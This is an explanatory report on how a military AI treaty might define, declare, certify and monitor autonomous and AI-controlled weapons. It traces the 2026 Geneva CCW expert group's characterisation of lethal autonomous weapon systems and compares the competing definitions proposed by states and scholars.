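# Defining and certifying AI-controlled weapons for a military AI treaty

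## What a treaty on military AI would have to identify

A military AI treaty would be an agreement among states to limit or prohibit some uses of artificial intelligence in war. No such treaty exists. The nearest candidate is a proposed set of rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and they may or may not use AI. Governments have discussed such rules at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to start drafting an instrument. The instrument will have to specify which weapons it covers. If the parties want to check each other's compliance, it will also need a way to tell those weapons from others.

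Two small attack drones can have the same airframe, camera, radio, onboard computer and explosive charge but differ in how their targets are chosen. A pilot flies one of them over a video link and chooses what it hits. The other flies to an area, searches for vehicles and dives on one that its software has picked. If a treaty restricts only the second drone, an inspector cannot tell from the outside which one it covers, because the difference is in the software. Both drones may even carry the same software, with an operator choosing the mode before launch. In that case, the inspector cannot classify either drone until the treaty specifies whether it covers every weapon that can select its own targets or only those set to do so.

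### Define, declare, certify, monitor

A limit that other states can check involves four tasks. The parties define the object they are limiting, and each party declares how many it holds. Inspectors certify that particular items match the declaration, and the parties then monitor one another for changes.

New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, defined an intercontinental ballistic missile as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Range depends on a missile's size and fuel, and it can be observed in flight tests. Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations, and every missile had a unique identifying number. To certify an entry, inspectors went to a base, chose a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors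 learned how many there were but very little about their design. Between inspections, each side notified the other when missiles moved or left service, and each monitored the other with satellites, which both had promised not to obstruct.

New START was still vulnerable to politics. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. But while inspections ran, the items the treaty limited were large metal objects that stayed the same from one visit to the next.

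The drones lack that advantage at every stage. The treaty has to define them by how they make decisions, which can't be measured the way length or range can. A declared total of drones reveals little about how many can choose their own targets, because a state can copy the necessary software onto the others. An inspector can certify only the software a drone carries at the time of the inspection. Satellites can count drones parked outdoors but can't detect what software they carry.

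### What a trained model does on a weapon

The software at issue is usually a trained model, which consists of a large file of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with numbers that are more or less random. They feed in examples, such as photographs on which people have marked the tanks, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and adjust every number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can distinguish tanks from lorries fairly reliably, although no programmer wrote a rule for doing so. An inspector who opened the file would find only numbers and no written instruction to attack tanks.

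Training normally takes place on large computers far from any battlefield. The weapon needs only the trained model, stored as a file of numbers, and a processor fast enough to run it. On a drone, the camera supplies images many times a second, and the processor combines each image with the stored numbers to produce a list of objects, each with a position and a confidence score. Ordinary code may then draw boxes around the objects on the pilot's screen, or it may also steer the drone toward the highest-scoring object and detonate the charge. The trained model can be identical in both cases, and the difference is a short piece of conventional code that connects its output to the controls.

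For this reason, finding a model on board a weapon does not establish whether AI controls it. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), one of the few detailed treatments of how inspection might work, describes a military machine as a collection of subsystems, such as sensing, communication, navigation, targeting and firing, each often with its own software. Any of them may use AI. A drone that navigates with a trained model but relies on a human to fire is an AI-enabled weapon, and few people want to ban it. The treaty is concerned with AI-controlled weapons, in which machine-learned software determines which target is selected or when force is used.

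Where in an attack does that determination fall? American military doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps:

- **Find:** detect something that might be a target.
- **Fix:** establish where it is and what it is.
- **Track:** keep following it as it moves.
- **Target:** decide whether to strike it and with what, including whether the law of war allows the strike.
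- **Engage:** carry out the strike.
- **Assess:** look at the result and decide whether to strike again.

The pilot of the first drone performs all six steps, helped by a camera. Software in the second performs at least the first five once someone has launched it. Many real cases fall between these two. For example, a pilot may choose a vehicle and then let software track it for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. In that case, a person does the targeting, and software does the tracking and part of the engaging. Diplomats in Geneva use a shorter list, the "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, which does not exactly match the six steps. "Selecting" could mean the decision in step four, or only choosing one of several objects from a class that a commander has already approved.

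The steps also don't have to happen in the same machine. Analysts or software at a headquarters may find and fix a target hours before a drone takes off. If software there recommended the target and an officer approved it in a few seconds, the drone itself could pass any inspection.

### Verification and Nitze's standard

"Verification" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here, because both apply to software. In computer science it means analysing whether a program behaves as it should. In arms control it means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping its obligations, a usage that Mittelsteadt took from United Nations bodies. Proof that a state's targeting software works exactly as designed might also prove that the state is breaking the treaty, while a weapon with very faulty software might comply because a person makes every decision to fire. From here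 on, the word has its arms-control meaning.

No verification system catches every violation, so negotiators need a standard for how much detection is enough. The usual one comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, whom Mittelsteadt quoted. Verification is effective under this standard if, when one party exceeds the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the other side can detect it early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Smaller violations may go undetected.

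The standard is demanding but clear for missiles. A state that wanted a decisive advantage would have to build many of them, and production lines and silos take months or years to build and are hard to hide. Both parts of the standard are harder to apply to drones. One drone that picks its own targets has no military significance and ten thousand probably do, but nobody has established how many it takes. A party could also keep ten thousand compliant, human-piloted drones in storage and convert them by loading a file, so the time between the first sign of cheating and its full military effect might be only days.

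Fast conversion partly offsets this problem, because the victim could also load its own software quickly and cancel the cheat's advantage. That would arguably meet Nitze's standard. But every careful party would then have to develop, test and store the software that the treaty exists to keep out of use, which would make the treaty a fairly weak limit.

Mittelsteadt assumed that a determined state with enough resources could deceive inspectors, but argued that imperfect methods are still worth having because a government that cannot be sure of escaping detection may decide not to cheat. This is reasonable, but deterrence requires a real chance of detection, and how likely inspectors would be to detect a software change is an open technical question.

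### The talks in Geneva

States discuss these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. In 2013 its members asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017. The Convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one state can block them.

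In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that did not to work on the same text. Support for negotiations grew as the text developed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was 76, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

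The first of the four tasks, definition, has at least a provisional answer. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains an agreed "characterisation" of LAWS, whose main criterion is whether a system can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough and the formula a mixed success.

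The other three have none. The report appears to contain no provision for states to declare their autonomous weapons to one another or for inspections. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, went through the report's contents a week later at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes. He listed the characterisation, prohibitions and rules drawn from international humanitarian law (the law of war), a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has nothing on declarations or inspections either. Under its closest provisions, each state reviews the legality of its own weapons, may choose to exchange practices with other states, and investigates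 incidents through "internal mechanisms".

One clause in that draft might have given inspectors something to count. Under it, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep the minimum quantity needed for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy those weapons afterwards. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph. In the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for wider cuts to the text, which also lost its references to design and development and to predictability,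 reliability, explainability and traceability.

This left a document mainly about how states use these weapons. Rules about use are as serious as rules about possession, but inspectors cannot check compliance with them by visiting a depot. Factories are also largely outside the document's scope. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) found that the framework puts few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities.

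The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a leading advocate of a treaty, set out the additions it considered indispensable in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule confining the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It proposed no declarations or inspections, so it would be wrong to conclude that a majority fought for inspections and lost. The omission fits the Convention's tradition of regulating conduct in war and relying on each state to discipline its own forces. At least one government has already objected to disclosure. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

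The report then went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service JURIST. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, a looser criterion than the one behind September's count of 76. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

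Because of the consensus rule, those objections were enough to block a mandate for treaty negotiations. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement calling this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both reactions are fair. The group may now draft an instrument, whereas before it could only collect elements for one, but a clause on declarations or inspections would need the agreement of every party, including Russia, the United States and Türkiye.

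## Automatic, autonomous, AI-enabled and AI-controlled weapons

The states drafting an instrument in Geneva could apply it to any of four classes of weapon. The classes overlap, and people often use their names interchangeably.

An automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. An autonomous weapon system may or may not use AI. An AI-enabled weapon uses machine-learned software for any function, even steadying a camera image. An AI-controlled weapon is one in which machine-learned software determines the target or the moment of attack.

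Two questions sort most cases: whether a person commands the attack, and whether the weapon contains machine-learned software.

| | No machine-learned software | Machine-learned software |
|---|---|---|
| **No human command to attack** | Landmine; Harpy drone | V2U drone |
| **A person commands the attack** | Wire-guided missile | Piloted drone that uses AI to steer |

In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. Homing on a radar signal doesn't require a trained model. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. How much it does alone is uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the V2U as fully autonomous but also says that nobody has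 yet fielded a drone that manages a whole mission by itself.

A treaty on automatic weapons would cover mines and tripwires but miss most of the weapons that worry the delegations in Geneva. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover the whole top row, restricting not only the V2U but also the Harpy and, unless the drafters exempted them, landmines. It would not cover a drone whose pilot approves every target the software highlights, however little thought the pilot gives each one.

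A treaty on AI-enabled weapons would cover the weapons in the right-hand column, including drones that use a trained model only to navigate. CSIS reports that such functions are already routine in Ukraine, so the treaty would restrict a large number of weapons that people fire, but it would not cover the Harpy. A treaty on AI-controlled weapons would come closest to addressing the usual worry about military AI. It would not cover the Harpy either, although the Harpy and the V2U both attack targets that no person has chosen.

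AI-controlled weapons only partly overlap with the top right-hand box. A radar-hunting drone might navigate with a trained model but choose its targets with a conventional receiver. It would be autonomous and AI-enabled but not AI-controlled. With another drone, the operator might choose a vehicle to attack and machine-learned software might decide when to detonate. That drone is AI-controlled because the software determines when it uses force, yet American policy would class it as semi-autonomous.

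### Definitions based on selecting and engaging targets

According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy under which the Pentagon approves such weapons. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not mention AI. A weapon that an operator supervises and can override is still autonomous if it can attack without the operator. A separate clause exempts mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities from the directive, so a landmine may meet the definition without falling under the policy.

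This wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the department dropped "human" before "operator" in 2023 but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same.

The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so under the American definition a commander who approves a class of object has not selected a target. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if, after an operator selects the target, software tracks it, guides the weapon to it and times the shot.

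Just Security tests this distinction with an example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones search the area for them one by one. An operator selected the formation, but software now has to identify which tanks belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous, and a treaty that borrowed its wording would leave the same question open.

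A second difficulty is that the two definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous because of what it can do and semi-autonomous because of what its owner intends it to do, so some weapons meet both definitions. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but that its users run it as a semi-autonomous one.

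The directive partly addresses this problem by generally requiring senior officials to approve a weapon with both modes before development and again before fielding, as they do for an autonomous weapon. The drone whose operator can switch modes would therefore count as autonomous. A drone whose software could select targets, but which has no mode "intended" for that purpose, would not need the review. Relying on intent may work inside one ministry, which can question its own programme managers, but foreign inspectors would have much more trouble establishing it.

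The American directive may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. If a treaty took its definition from American policy, the United States could rewrite that definition every year on its own.

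The ICRC uses a similar but more detailed test. Its 2016 definition covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Under this definition, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes damaging, neutralising or destroying it. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) includes this among the twelve official definitions it collects.

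The detail in the ICRC's list addresses an objection that the scholar Heather Roff made to the American definition. She argued that it was unclear whether "select" includes detecting the target, and that if it doesn't, readers have to assume a person does the detecting. But the ICRC's list doesn't specify whether a weapon must perform every function on it or only one. If one is enough, most homing missiles are autonomous, because they track a target even when a pilot has chosen it. If a weapon must perform them all, a state could keep a drone outside the definition by having another aircraft do the searching.

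### Definitions with a higher threshold

Britain used to define autonomy much more narrowly. In its 2017 doctrine, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Britain had explained in Geneva the year before that such a system would understand what its commander wanted and, perhaps more importantly, why. The ministry also declared in the 2017 doctrine that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Because the V2U does not meet that definition, the UK could have bought thousands of them without making the declaration false.

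Taddeo and Blanchard thought in 2022 that AI was very unlikely ever to acquire the understanding this test requires. That now looks less certain. Just Security cites the company Scale AI, which describes "agentic warfare" in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions. Whether such a system *understands* an order is a philosophical question that no inspector could settle by examining a weapon. Britain replaced the doctrine in 2022 with a softer text that is still narrower than the American definition.

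Taddeo and Blanchard, then at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a definition of autonomous weapons drawn from computer science. Its central idea is that an autonomous weapon changes its own internal states to reach a goal. An internal state is the configuration of a system at a given moment. Suppose a weapon's software has three states, search, track and attack, and moves from search to track when an object matches a stored image by at least 80 percent. This software changes its internal state without anyone's help. If it can also revise the 80 percent threshold based on experience, it changes its *transition rules*, which is a form of learning.

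Their definition requires the first ability and treats the second as optional, so both rule-based and learning systems can be autonomous. The weapon must also be deployed to exert physical force and be able to "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention. A weapon that meets these conditions counts as autonomous even if a human supervises it. The "or" makes the definition wider than the American one in this respect. Read literally, the definition covers a missile that attacks by itself after an operator has chosen the target.

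They exclude landmines, reasoning that a mine pursues no goal and merely reacts to a trigger. This is clear enough for a mine that someone steps on, but some naval mines count passing ships and explode under a later one. This count is an internal state that changes without anyone's intervention. It is hard to say whether such a mine has a goal or only a more complicated trigger, and a treaty would need an answer because navies own many of them.

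### Lundgren and Wood's objections

Lundgren and Wood (2026) criticised both families of definition, calling the first the "standard" view and the second the "demanding" view. Their draft, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is dated 3 November 2026, less than two weeks before the Review Conference opened.

They first note that the standard definition covers weapons that armies have used for decades, including landmines, missiles that home in on radars, and systems that intercept incoming missiles. These weapons have different uses and raise different legal questions, so a single category helps little in writing rules for them. The ICRC included existing weapons on purpose, reasoning that people can use what makes some of them acceptable to judge new ones. This is a good reason to use a broad definition in discussion. It is also an adequate reason to use one in a treaty, provided that the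 treaty doesn't impose the same obligation on everything the definition covers.

Their next objection is that nothing in the phrase "weapon system" limits it to machines. American researchers in the Second World War tried to attach small incendiary bombs to bats, and armies still send dogs into combat. A soldier can also select and engage targets without further input, and NATO's glossary counts personnel among the components of a weapon system, but a government is very unlikely to declare its infantry under an autonomous weapons treaty. A more realistic example is a chatbot that picks out foreign users online and sends them propaganda. It selects targets and, in a sense, engages them, because the American definition does not specify what engaging involves.

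The third objection concerns the word "can". A weapon with a broken sensor can't select anything, so on a strict reading it stops being an autonomous weapon until someone repairs it. Lundgren and Wood call this a small quibble that becomes a problem in law. It is also a problem in arms control, because a party could remove a part from each weapon before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

Strict definitions avoid some of these problems but are easier to abuse. Lundgren and Wood cite Britain's former test as an example of a definition that can exclude every weapon a state owns. They argue that a definition should not depend on whether the thing it defines exists yet. France had gone further in 2016, when it told the Geneva talks that lethal autonomous weapons had no link at all to the military chain of command and did "not currently exist".

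The opposite fault is a definition under which every covered weapon is already unlawful. Lundgren and Wood accuse Taddeo and Blanchard of this, in three steps:

1. Their definition covers weapons that can change their own programming after deployment.
2. Nobody can test such a weapon properly, because it may no longer behave as it did in the test. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and an unpredictable weapon may also violate the Protocol's ban on indiscriminate attacks.
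3. The definition therefore leaves only one possible conclusion, a complete ban, and decides the debate before it begins.

The argument works against a definition that *requires* such changes. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote only that a weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, and they stated that rule-based systems qualify. They do require that a weapon can change its internal state, but nearly all software does this, and it poses no special obstacle to testing. They invited the misreading by describing the definition elsewhere in the article as though it required the ability to adapt. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later papers criticise autonomous weapons on the assumption that the weapons keep learning in the field. Still, the published definition does not make every covered weapon unlawful.

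China's 2018 position paper listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets. Humanitarian law already prohibits attacks of that kind, so a ban on weapons with all five characteristics would add almost nothing, and a state could avoid it by adding an off switch. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria behind China's support for a ban technologically and logically implausible.

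One valid criticism of Taddeo and Blanchard is that they define a weapon partly by the purpose for which someone deploys it. An armed autonomous drone would fall outside the definition during a reconnaissance flight, then fall within it again if its commander changed the mission halfway. A state could hardly declare how many autonomous weapons it owned if the number changed with their missions.

### A base definition with modules

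Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which people add terms, or modules, for a particular purpose. The base covers machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" means that broken weapons still count.

The second repair solves only part of the problem. A drone with a faulty processor is still an autonomous weapon under the base definition. But a drone stored without its target-selection software isn't faulty, and it functions properly as a piloted drone. Whether it "can" select targets depends on how much work a state may do on it first, which the base definition doesn't specify.

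The main modules specify the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. Six narrower modules cover features such as mobility, swarming and explosive force. Lundgren and Wood expect users to add others.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people can serve as an example. With a module for the target class, and another for machine learning that is not on Lundgren and Wood's list, a treaty clause might read:

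> A prohibited weapon is a machine-based weapon system that is designed to attack people, that when working properly can identify, select and engage them without human input at the time, and in which machine-learned software selects them.

The base definition alone would cover the landmine, the Harpy and the V2U. The words "designed to attack people" exclude the Harpy, which attacks radars, but not the anti-personnel mine. The final phrase excludes the mine. The full clause therefore covers roughly what campaigners call killer robots, and a state could accept it without giving up its missile defences.

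Negotiators would then argue about the modules. A drone might have a trained model that recognises both lorries and people, and a short list in its software of the objects it may attack. If the list contains only lorries, its owner will describe it as a weapon against objects. But it will still kill the driver, and a technician can add "person" to the list in a minute. Lundgren and Wood accept that weapons against objects may be lethal by design, since many of them destroy crewed vehicles. States with large stocks of such drones would insist on the word "designed", and states that want a wide ban would insist on "capable of", repeating the old dispute between intention and capability over another part of the definition.

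Modules still help somewhat, because a state that opposes a ban on its anti-missile guns can ask for a module that exempts them instead of rejecting the definition of an autonomous weapon. Other states can then offer something in return for dropping that specific objection. A treaty can also attach different duties to different classes, such as a ban for one and testing requirements for another. Lundgren and Wood want those who write definitions to be open about the political aims behind them. That is a lot to expect in Geneva, where a state can block the text over a module whose consequences it dislikes as easily as over a single definition. The states that resist new rules have already accepted the September characterisation, which resembles the base definition.

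### Why "contains AI" is a poor threshold

A treaty on military AI could try to avoid defining autonomy by restricting weapons that contain AI, or by treating AI as one of the modules, as the example clause does. It would then depend on a definition of AI, and governments don't agree on one. Hepworth and colleagues compare several official definitions. The one from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Australian Army's covers techniques that automate functions people associate with human intelligence. A receiver that picks out hostile radar signals by comparing them with a stored library arguably meets the Australian definition, because recognising an enemy radar used to be a job for a trained operator. Whether it meets the OECD definition depends on whether looking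 up a match counts as inferring.

Restricting the term to machine learning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose two missiles each attack any object whose heat signal exceeds a threshold. For the first missile, an engineer studies test results and sets the threshold at 0.7. For the second, another engineer runs a program that tries many thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the most accurate, which is also 0.7. The second method is a very simple kind of machine learning. The two missiles carry the same code and the same threshold and will attack the same objects, but only the second contains machine-learned software.

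Some software is clearly AI, such as an image-recognition model with millions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. A treaty could cover only models above a certain size, but designers would then have a reason to stay just below it or to get the same behaviour from conventional code. A treaty on AI-enabled weapons would have this problem for every program on board, while a treaty on AI-controlled weapons would have it only for the software that chooses targets or times the attack.

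Machine learning may deserve separate treatment. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that adaptive systems are harder to predict, which makes it harder to test them and to hold someone responsible for what they do. The argument is strongest for weapons that continue to learn after deployment. Other weapons use a model that developers trained and then froze before deployment. Such a model may still make strange mistakes, which is a reason to test it thoroughly, but it doesn't change between the test and the attack.

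Autonomy is hard to measure too, because it varies from one function to another within the same weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. In their account, a precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person does the targeting. The SGR-1, a sentry gun made by Samsung, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but it stays where soldiers put it and doesn't fire on its own.

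If a treaty simply counted autonomous functions, the munition would score two or three out of four and the gun would score one. If the gun's trigger were also autonomous, the gun would choose and shoot people by itself but still score only two.

Engineers have tried to replace the count with levels. Firlej and Taeihagh mention Sheridan's ten-level ranking and the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. They also list the factors such a scale has to include: how often the machine needs its operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how many of a mission's decisions it can handle. A weapon may do well on one of these and badly on another. The Harpy needs no operator after launch but handles only one kind of target. A piloted drone with good recognition software may identify dozens of kinds but wait for permission each time.

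Computer scientists distinguish sharply between automatic and autonomous systems, according to Taddeo and Blanchard, who draw the line at the ability to change internal states without another agent's intervention. Lundgren and Wood prefer a sliding scale and quote an ICRC report that found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Even if Taddeo and Blanchard are right, their line is of limited use to a treaty. The munition and the sentry gun both run software that changes state, so they probably fall on the same side. A treaty can at least distinguish these two weapons if it names the functions a person must perform.

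## The definition agreed in Geneva in 2026, tested on existing weapons

Paragraph 25 of the expert group's report characterises LAWS in an opening sentence and three sub-paragraphs, A to C. Delegates argued over it almost to the end. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, lists drafts from December 2025, June 2026 and July 2026, a separate sheet of suggestions for this paragraph from 31 August, and another draft from 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, In den Bosch, asked delegates that day to leave the paragraph alone because it might still change. The group adopted it on 4 September.

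The opening sentence differs in four places from the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025. EJIL: Talk! quotes the final version.

| Element | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The system | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
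| Lethality | Not in the opening sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

Sub-paragraph A deals with targets that people choose in advance, B with attacks that kill nobody, and C with later changes to the characterisation.

### Components, functions and people

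The words "functionally integrated" meant that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate, as EJIL: Talk! explains. A launcher is part of a missile battery because the missile cannot fly without it. A military weather station that supplies the battery with data is not, because the battery can fire without the data. Mexico wanted to keep the phrase because it made clear that the parts did not have to be in the same machine. Britain objected that the phrase had no agreed definition. On 31 August, In den Bosch replaced it with "operate together", which he said conveyed the same meaning, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's debate.

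EJIL: Talk! doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers design a launcher for its missile, but sensors, analysis software and weapons on a network can work together much more loosely. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may confirm what it is, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack it. Different equipment may do each job in the next attack, so the combination that counts as a LAWS would change, and an inspector might not be able to tell in advance what to examine.

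The looser wording could cover a headquarters program that sends targets straight to a drone. It should not cover software that only advises an officer, because the officer's approval is a human intervention. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that an earlier draft left out AI decision-support systems. Australia told the August session that it did not read the text as intended to cover them.

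The three critical functions look like a demanding test because a weapon must perform all of them. The November 2024 draft had "identify and/or select, and engage", according to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, whereas the later drafts join the three with "and". An operator supplies a target profile, such as the shape of a certain tank, and the weapon searches for objects that match. A state might therefore argue that the operator did the identifying and that its weapon performs only two of the three functions.

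The first sentence of sub-paragraph A rules out this argument, because a weapon can still fall within the characterisation when a person determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the December draft, saying that an operator "sets the parameters" was enough to make the argument. Sari concludes that the division of labour between operator and machine matters more than the choice between "and" and "or", since people contribute to identification and selection even when the weapon is genuinely autonomous.

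The change to the human role is harder to interpret. Suppose a sailor supervises an automatic gun and can stop it at any time. Under the December wording, he intervenes in the gun's tasks only if he stops it. Under the adopted wording, his government could argue that he is "operating the system" and that supervision is a form of intervention. The argument probably fails, because a gun that completes its attack when he does nothing is capable of attacking without him. A gun that waits for him to approve each shot cannot attack without him, unless the waiting is only a setting he can turn off.

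Sub-paragraph C keeps the characterisation open to change, and the December version also mentioned the possible exclusion of certain types of systems. Cameroon wanted this openness so that the rules could keep pace with technology. Türkiye said it regards the characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. A week later, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the text was meant to withstand the test of time, according to another United Nations transcript. A state that dislikes how paragraph 25 classifies one of its weapons can therefore ask for an exemption, but under the consensus rule every other state must agree to it.

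### Capability, design purpose or primary function

A weapon may be able to do things that its designers never intended and that its users rarely use it for. India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". According to the UN transcript of 31 August, China went further and proposed limiting the characterisation to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of an autonomous system that marks targets or lights up a battlefield. Such a system might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China thought it would be a mistake to regulate it as a highly lethal weapon.

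In den Bosch replied that armies have often used weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, an anti-aircraft weapon that proved very effective against tanks. He added that intentions are not always clear. Ireland regarded any reference to design as a loophole.

China's example shows a drawback of the capability test, which is that it covers some weapons that kill only by accident. But China's remedy relies on intention, as the American directive does, and would have let each owner decide what its weapons are primarily for.

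A small change in wording nearly reopened the dispute. The chair's revision of 31 August referred to components "that operate together to identify, select and engage a target". Ireland pointed out that "to" could imply design and intent, and Ireland, Britain and Russia asked for "can" to be restored. The adopted phrase, "is capable of", settles the point more firmly than "can" would have.

Before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch also read out a set of understandings, recorded in the United Nations transcript of the last day. Under these understandings, the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and the characterisation does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said. The group had considered proposals to use such criteria but had not adopted them. When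 he invited comments, only Türkiye took the floor, and it did not dispute the point. A chair's statement carries less weight than the text, and China or India could raise design purpose again when the group drafts an instrument.

### Lethality

The talks have had the word "lethal" in their title from the start, but states disagree about what it excludes. Humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Many delegations therefore wanted the rules to cover weapons that maim people or destroy buildings without killing anyone. Others insisted that the group's mandate covered only lethal weapons.

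The May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person". According to Sari, the chair dropped the definition that September because he thought it unnecessary. Sub-paragraph B remained, and under it a LAWS is still a LAWS when its use causes only injury or damage.

Some states also wanted the opening sentence to mention lethality. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force or causing death to a person", and In den Bosch put "with lethal force" into his revision of 31 August. He told delegates that he needed the words to get consensus. In the transcribed debate, Panama asked what the phrase meant and whether a weapon would fall outside the text if a civilian lost a limb but survived. Austria and Nigeria thought the addition contradicted sub-paragraph B. Russia could accept it but noted that international law does not define lethal force, and preferred a reference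 to lethal consequences. In den Bosch offered a definition from criminal law, where lethal force means force that a reasonable person would expect to cause death or serious injury.

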